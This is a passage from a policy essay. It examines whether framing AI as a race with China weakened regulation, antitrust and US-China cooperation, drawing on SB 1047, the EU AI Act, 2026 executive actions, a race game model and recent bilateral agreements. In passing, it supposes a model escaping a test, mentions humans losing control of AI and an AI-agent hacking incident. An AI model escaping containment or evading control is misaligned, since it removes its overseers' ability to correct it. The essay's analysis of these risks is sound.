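| November 2026: controls on overseas data centres | Protecting America's lead in the AI race | The Huang scandal for the timing; Chinese use of rented chips for the content | Weak, and strong that the scandal affected the timing |

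## Judging its effect on domestic regulation and antitrust

People used the race with China to argue both for selling it chips and for withholding them. In domestic policy, critics think the race is used only to argue against regulation. They say that whenever someone proposes rules for AI companies, someone else replies that China won't restrict its own companies, and the rules get weaker.

Lobbyists mention China in most fights over AI and would have won some of those fights anyway, so a list of weakened rules would not prove that mentioning China made the difference. The cases where they mentioned it and lost are just as informative.

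### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, sets out the critics' case most fully in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing danger. A country that believes this will try to win first and write the rules later. If its rival believes the same, both loosen their rules out of fear of each other and both become less safe.

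Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three claims are true, and he thinks all three are false. The claims are that a lead gained through speed lasts, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of hasty release.

He cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as evidence on whether leads last. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Part of that narrowing is an artefact, because models that approach full marks score close together however different their abilities. In spring 2026, American government testers using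 harder tests still found a short American lead of about eight months.

His evidence that rules do little to slow an industry comes mostly from outside AI. After a 1992 reform, the American drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Firms that completed a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Neither figure shows that an industry moves faster with regulation than without it. The drug figure compares a slow regulator with a faster one, and the firms that completed the British scheme were probably stronger to begin with.

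Abiri's evidence from China is more relevant, but it is mixed. To show that China isn't a lawless competitor, he notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. A similar delay would use up most of an eight-month lead. But he also reports that most leading Chinese models later passed review within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, which supports his view that a rule's design matters more than its existence.

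He accepts that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. An AI company that opposes regulation because it fears similar costs isn't necessarily using competition with China as an excuse.

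The security assumption matters most, because the other two only support it. Abiri argues that if a rival gets the same capabilities a few months later, the leader has traded a brief advantage for lasting dangers, such as models that help small groups make biological weapons. The counterargument is that a few months can be valuable if the leader uses them for defence, for instance by fixing flaws in its own software before others can find them. But this supports giving defenders controlled early access, which is a kind of oversight.

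Most of this concerns whether sacrificing rules is wise. Whether the race frame has weakened any rules is a separate question, because an argument's merit doesn't determine whether it persuades people. On that second question, Abiri relies heavily on speeches and company submissions, which aren't enough to answer it.

Abiri gives one example of rules whose text changed. In July 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, along with an unrealistic demand that all model output be accurate. They kept the political content rules and the security assessments. Some scholars attribute the easing to the contest with the United States, but a government that simply wanted economic growth could have made the same changes. Abiri concedes that Beijing's deliberations are closed and that outsiders have to infer its motives.

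### California's SB 1047

American legislators argue in public, so their decisions are easier to trace. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024). It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks.

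Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, cited China most directly. In its letter to Wiener, the firm said that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", which made this "the worst time" for unproven burdens (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It also warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China. OpenAI (2024) mentioned China only once, in a sentence about how federal rules would help the United States keep its competitive advantage. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, told the governor in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security.

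Other opponents argued against the bill without citing China. In a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the science of AI safety was too immature to build a law on and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. She mentioned American competitiveness in passing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was concerned about small businesses and about duplicating federal work.

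The bill did get weaker. On 15 August, Wiener removed a proposed state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's supporters, attributes the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

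These cuts match the opponents' practical complaints. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that company officers would have to swear to risks nobody could measure, and that the new division could change the bill's thresholds at will. Anthropic had also proposed amendments, some of which went into the bill, and then gave it measured support. The bill kept the yearly audit and the safety assessment before release, which were among the requirements that slowed developers most. Wiener would more likely have cut these if fear of China had driven the changes.

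The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China or any other foreign rival. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also rejected an argument central to OpenAI's case against the bill, that California should not regulate threats to national security.

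A veto message is a public justification and may not reveal every motive. But a politician about to disappoint his own party's legislators has good reason to add a popular argument if he believes it, so Newsom's silence about competition with China is some evidence that it didn't motivate him. He did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position may worry more about companies moving to Texas than about China overtaking America.

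In September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, which the state Senate had passed by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits the earlier bill's outside audits and shutdown powers. Talk of a race with China had grown much louder over those twelve months, after DeepSeek's R1 and the White House's AI Action Plan, yet California still went from a veto to a law, though a lighter one. This suggests that such talk does not reliably stop regulation.

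### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as a small part of Trump's budget bill. The vote is weak evidence that any argument for the ban persuaded members, because they were voting on taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted against it.

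The Senate version, written by Ted Cruz, made it a condition of federal money. Supporters argued for it largely by citing the rivalry with China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Cruz's staff said that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race" by sparing developers conflicting state laws. The trade association INCOMPAS (2025) called the plan essential to winning that race. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more practical complaint, saying it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

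On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the argument's defeat, because a weaker ban might have passed. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have halved the ban to five years and spared laws on child safety and on imitations of performers. Cruz said it could have "passed easily". Blackburn withdrew her support on the last evening, and once the ban was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

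Blackburn told MeriTalk, a technology news site, that the ban on AI regulation could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Some Republican senators liked their own states' AI laws or worried that popular internet grants were at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Polls had found that large majorities supported safety rules even if they somewhat slowed AI development, so senators risked little by voting against the ban.

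Opponents could reject the moratorium without denying that there was a race. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who joined Blackburn in proposing the amendment, had said at Cruz's hearing in May that "we want to win against China". Both sides also invoked China in the dispute. Cruz named it among those who "hated the moratorium", while the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) quotes an opponent who called the wider bill "a massive giveaway to China" because it would sell radio frequencies that the armed forces use.

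Cruz kept making the argument after his defeat. When he presented a new framework for AI policy in September 2025, he warned that losing to China would be "devastating for global values", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. Trump could act without Congress, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order on state AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws, but it set up a Justice Department team to sue states over them and threatened some of the states' broadband money. Trump justified it by saying the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy. The order is weak evidence that this frame changed his mind, because he had already wanted the ban in July and his allies in the technology industry had asked for it.

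Congress has since moved towards pairing a ban on state AI laws with federal rules. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and require audits twice a year of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft came after a year of warnings about China, and its ban was less than a third as long as the original. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By late September, News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the midterm elections.

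### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act

Europe's champions were champions in the older industrial sense, and their rivals were mostly American. In autumn 2023, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should impose binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, as the European Parliament wanted. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising young developers.

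Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the rules could kill the company. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that the best regulation would be little use if Europe had no AI companies of its own. On 18 November Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules.

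Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The law presumes that a model falls in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials then expected that threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but no European model. Freely licensed open models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral.

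France and Germany therefore failed to prevent binding rules but got terms that their companies could accept. This is better evidence of influence than anything in California, because the governments negotiated on behalf of identifiable companies, and the final text imposed lighter requirements on those companies than on their American competitors.

Other explanations remain, however. Italy joined the other two without having a comparable company to protect. More than 150 executives, including some from Siemens and Airbus, had signed an open letter in June saying the draft would damage European competitiveness. A size threshold also makes sense on safety grounds alone, and Wiener used one in California even though the regulated companies were local.

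President Macron complained after the deal that Europe was regulating faster than its competitors, but France voted for the Act in February 2024 with the other 26 member states. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt that France had misled them by presenting Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to American technology. Governments can protect a company to serve national goals that the company's owners may not share.

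### Guarding a national asset

A government that sees its country's best models as national assets may want to control them more tightly. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had made leading developers share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, writes that Trump called the requirement radical and said it threatened to cede America's lead to China. Less than a year and a half later, Trump signed his own order, which let the government see models before their public release.

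Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says the agencies must then design a system in which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release, and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

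Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers at first. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". Two years earlier, OpenAI had told California that national-security risks from AI were a matter for the federal government.

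Lawfare regards the result as licensing in practice. The framework's terms are also secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it, and in November The Information found that the administration was still refusing to release details.

The form of the June action seems to reflect the national-asset view. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the more widely available of the two models. If the government had feared only that people would use the model for hacking, a rule based on nationality would have made little sense, since Americans commit cybercrimes too. But export law deals with transfers to foreigners, and an official who wanted the model off the market quickly might have used it whatever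 the concern was. In the end, Americans lost access as well.

There are at least three other explanations for these interventions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Officials could have feared a strong hacking tool without thinking of any race. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic after their dispute over military uses of Claude. That motive may have affected how roughly officials treated the company, but it can't explain why they restricted OpenAI's models two weeks later. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) treats the order as part of Trump's habit of governing through broad personal discretion. This explains the secrecy and the case-by-case decisions well, but it explains the choice of AI models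 as a target less well.

The new models' hacking abilities are probably the main cause of the controls, with the national-asset view influencing whom officials wanted to keep the models from. The episode counts against the idea that talk of a race always frees companies from control. Critics of the new controls soon used that talk against the administration, but it didn't stop officials from restricting either company. RANE warned that the limits could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory", which is close to what Trump had said about Biden's order.

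### Breaking up large technology companies

In antitrust, the argument is that breaking up a large American technology company would leave its market to a Chinese one. Zuckerberg had this argument ready in his notes in 2018. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook anyway in December 2020, during Trump's first term, to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and later administrations continued the case.

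In November 2025, a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled for the company, by then called Meta. He found that it no longer had a monopoly because so many people were spending time on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok, a Chinese competitor, helped Meta win, but in an ordinary commercial way. The judge didn't have to regard Meta as America's representative to rule for it.

Google made the argument openly in its search antitrust case. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the Justice Department asked him to make it sell its Chrome browser. When the hearing on remedies opened in April 2025, Google said the department's proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China. Trump's Justice Department kept asking for the sale. In September Mehta refused to order it, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts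 and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He reasoned mainly that AI chatbots had brought new competition to search and that selling Chrome was a poor fit for the offence. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in parts of online advertising.

Under Biden, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences for the industry. Officials may have been thinking of the race with China, but Anthropic had also objected that losing Google's investment would hurt the company and reduce competition, which is a normal antitrust concern.

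Judges have to apply laws about competition in particular markets, and those laws leave little room for the national champion argument. Agencies have much more freedom, especially in choosing which cases to bring. If officials leave a company alone because they want it to compete with Chinese companies, there will be no lawsuit and probably no public explanation. The argument may therefore have been most successful in antitrust cases that were never brought.

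## Judging its effect on agreements between the United States and China

If talk of an AI race has stopped Washington and Beijing from limiting AI together, there will be little direct evidence of it, because a treaty that nobody proposes leaves as little trace as an antitrust case that nobody brings. We can still ask whether the argument for such an effect is coherent and whether it fits the agreements that the two governments did make.

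### How talk of a race could start one

The argument is that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. American officials say they are racing China. Chinese officials conclude that the United States won't hold back, so they spend more on AI. American officials then take that spending as proof that they were right.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States and China aren't clearly in an AI race yet. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take Washington's decision to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that even the United States isn't racing consistently. They worry that Beijing will come to believe the American account of a race and act on it.

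A simple game shows how two governments could end up in a race that neither wanted. Each chooses to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and the first in each pair is the American one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both hold back, but a government that holds back alone gets nothing. Each government's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If Washington puts China's chance of holding back at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average to Washington, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if *p* is at least two-thirds.

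Suppose Washington starts out 75 per cent confident that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so Washington holds back. After a year of alarming speeches, its confidence falls to 60 per cent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. China's plans haven't changed, but once Beijing sees the United States racing, its best reply is to race too, and each government then has good evidence that the other can't be trusted.

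Race talk can also encourage racing by making victory look more valuable. If officials expect lasting dominance, they may value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, however much they trust China. With a smaller increase, to 3.5, Washington would need to be 80 per cent confident that China would hold back before doing so itself, and at 4 it would need to be certain.

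Both governments will race even if only one believes in the bigger prize. If Washington values it at 5 and Beijing still values it at 3, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race because 2 is better than 0. Each will get 2 instead of the 4 it could have had if both had held back.

Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI resembles the version of the game in which trust matters. They call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. One reason they give is that Chinese and American users can run the same open model at the same time without taking anything from each other. This describes booking assistants well, but not cyberwarfare, where one side's advantage is the other's weakness. But they also count avoiding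 mistakes as a benefit of cooperation, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a lead in AI is really worth 5. If it were, officials who said so would be describing the race correctly, and the race would continue even if they stopped talking about it. Nobody has identified a fixed point at which the race ends, but a lead could become much more valuable if AI speeds up its own development.

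#### What the game leaves out

In the game, each government chooses once. Real governments choose again every year, so cooperation can last even with a prize of 5. Suppose each government holds back as long as the other does, but both race forever once either has raced. The government that races first gains 1 point immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Neither government gains overall by racing first if both value each round at least a third as much as the one before.

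This solution works only if the governments can detect a breach and there are later rounds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Someone who believes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence wins for good expects no later rounds, and so sees no future cooperation to lose. Of the four claims in the national-champion image, the claim that the race has a finishing line probably does the most harm to cooperation.

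The game also treats each country as a single player, although American companies would still be racing one another if China held back. And it leaves out the possibility that humans lose control of the technology. If racing together could be a catastrophe for everyone, its payoff might be below zero, and a government that believed this would rather fall behind than race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would race anyway, by the Cold War logic of "Better dead than Red". Schmidt and Wang had themselves promoted the race. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged America to win the AI competition, and Wang had paid for the advertisement about winning the AI war.

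The most important omission is that governments have more than two options. They can train models as fast as possible and still agree on whom to call when something goes wrong.

### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025

If talk of an AI race prevents agreements, there should be fewer agreements when such talk is more intense. The first agreements came during the Biden administration, whose officials had already set out to keep the largest possible lead in chips.

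In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together on the risks, but the declaration created no duties. China attended even though Washington had tightened its chip controls about two weeks earlier.

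Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had moved from CSET to the White House before the first chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

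The firmest result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to let AI make the decision, and they agreed on no way to verify compliance. The statement still had some substance. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and that a nuclear power losing ground might find automation attractive.

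At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on technology. The race frame seems to have influenced the American refusal, but a country with no prospect of winning the race can also have reasons not to sign. Britain refused too, and its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

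### The agreements of 2026

President Trump's administration had held no official AI dialogue with China for well over a year when the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations were discussing how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest models. Five days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

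Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared the next step with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* on 20 September that the Americans had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. It said the leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

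The announcement didn't define "incident", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps matter because a government whose model has just escaped from a test has a strong reason to decide that the escape doesn't count as an incident.

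Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington extended its chip controls to overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might violate a rule covering any military decision but comply with one covering only major actions.

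The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). For now, the understanding is a weaker commitment than the one on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

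| Step | What the two governments accepted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | Any duties |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of official talks | A joint statement or a second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A way to check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | A definition of an incident |
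| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | A matching Chinese account, and details |

American race talk was much more prominent in 2026 than in 2023, yet 2026 produced at least as many agreements. Often the same people talked about a race and helped make the agreements. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, and in September he negotiated the incident channel. Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and less than two weeks later he approved the dialogue. This record contradicts the simple version of the self-fulfilling argument, in which race talk makes rivals unable to agree.

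### Hotlines and speed limits

A narrower version of the argument is stronger, because none of these agreements slows either country's AI development. A hotline makes an accidental war less likely whether or not the two countries are racing, so in the game it would add roughly the same amount to every payoff and leave the choice between racing and holding back unchanged. The agreements are therefore weak evidence about whether Washington and Beijing could accept limits on the models they build.

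Washington has refused limits on AI and has given the race with China as its reason. When company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, the administration flatly rejected the idea, citing fierce competition with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Trump said slowing down would help China catch up. When he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

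This is the best evidence that framing AI as a race has affected what the two countries can agree on. The reason Trump gave fits the policy closely, since the United States would lose part of its lead if it slowed down and China did not. But he had also opposed AI regulation at home on other grounds, such as the burden on companies, so he might have refused even without a rival.

China didn't want a slowdown either. Its Foreign Ministry objected to the American companies' proposal, and a pause would have kept China in second place. Even if the US government dropped the national-champion language, it would still need China to agree to a slowdown.

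Some forms of cooperation fall between a hotline and a speed limit. According to Lawder and Freifeld (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Governments that understand each other's tests could later agree on which ones a model must pass. In May, though, Bessent had said the United States would build its own practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world".

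Small steps can lead to larger ones, but not quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons until 1972, and they were building missiles for most of the time in between.

### Why Washington rejects common rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. The US government had also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI.

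Trump repeated the objection to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, a few hours before he met Xi. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes from the White House press pool, he opposes any "robust regulation" that would stifle the technology. The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist regulation" instead. That wording, which is closer to what Kratsios wrote, would leave room for national rules and for deals between two governments, whereas "robust" would rule out strict rules of any kind. In both reports, he also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

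These statements are mostly about sovereignty and innovation, and their arguments would apply even without a Chinese rival. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, even though global health was not seen as a race with China. An administration that dislikes international bodies in general would probably reject one for AI too. The idea of a race with China therefore explains the refusal to slow down better than it explains the refusal to accept global rules, though critics often treat the two as a single policy.

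### Whether a secure lead should come first

People who accept the race frame argue that trying to win makes a rival willing to negotiate, and that giving up the lead would end the talks. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States had the lead, and that he didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claim Washington asked for the September talks because it was afraid of falling behind, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side says the other entered the talks out of weakness, as negotiators and their supporters usually do.

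The timing of the talks gives Bessent's argument little support. American models were ahead from 2024 through 2026, but the two governments held official AI talks in 2024 and 2026 and none in 2025. A lead that lasted the whole period can't explain why the talks stopped and restarted. The lead might still be necessary for talks, since nobody has seen what an American government would do if American models were behind.

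Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious version of the argument in 2024. He thought a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of its advantage to take extra time over safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This addresses a weakness in the critics' case, because a government that is barely ahead risks losing its lead if it is careful and its rival isn't.

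Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would go this way. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation whose damage Americans could bear. A monopoly on such a powerful technology could also help a would-be dictator at home. Finally, the plan assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. Trump's refusal to slow down supports this last objection, because American companies were asking for more time and he cited the country's lead as a reason to refuse.

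The security dilemma is a further problem, because a lead large enough to reassure Washington would also frighten Beijing. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles only when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that rivals may find it easier to bargain as equals.

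The critics haven't shown that deeper cooperation would follow if Americans stopped talking about a race. Verification would remain difficult, and Rendall and colleagues accept that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which most inspections would miss. They put more hope in shared safety research. No country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system, so it makes sense to share methods of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A government could do the same with AI and still believe it was in a race.

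Some analysts on both sides expect progress within these limits. An assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising and that the May summit had made the discussion more pragmatic. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. The agreements since then fit both assessments.

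### What else could explain the agreements

**Fear of incidents** explains the content of the agreements well. The May talks followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. The US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the flaws in their systems. Over the summer, OpenAI and the evaluator METR published investigations of a hacking incident that involved AI agents and Hugging Face. We would expect governments alarmed by such events to want an incident channel and talks about criminals, even if they still believed they were in a race.

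**The trade truce** explains who did the negotiating and where. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would remove its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies. Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then discussed AI with the Chinese in the same meetings as rare earths and tariffs. A government that wants to keep a truce benefits from announcing progress on something, and AI may have been a convenient subject. But the two sides didn't always make progress on trade and AI together. In Shenzhen they announced no tariff cuts but, according to Bessent, reached an understanding on military AI.

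**The leaders' personal diplomacy** probably explains the timing and some of the vagueness. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and both leaders needed results from each summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes Trump's unusual warmth towards Xi in September and a summit without major breakthroughs. Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it, which also fits this explanation. But warmth can't be essential, since Biden and Xi reached the understanding on nuclear weapons with much less of it.

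The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 may help distinguish between these explanations. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump expects Xi to attend, and the future of the tariff truce will probably depend on their meeting. If the trade talks fail and the AI dialogue stalls with them, the dialogue was mostly part of the truce. Fear of incidents is the better explanation if officials keep exchanging warnings about dangerous models after a quarrel over tariffs.

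## Comparing it with the image of AI as shared infrastructure

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but they describe it very differently in public. Trump talks about winning a race. In a July speech in Shanghai, transcribed in *Full text*, Xi (2026) placed AI in a line with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said that developing it "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

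Xi was using the shared-infrastructure frame, which presents AI as a common resource to build, open and maintain. It has all four parts that Entman looked for in a frame. In this frame, the problem is that most of the world lacks good access to AI, and the cause is that a few countries and companies hold the chips and the best models. The judgement is that this is unfair, and the remedy is to build more and share it. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the same case at the Shanghai conference, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology. People also promote this frame for their own reasons, so it needs the same tests as its rival.

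### Four versions of the frame

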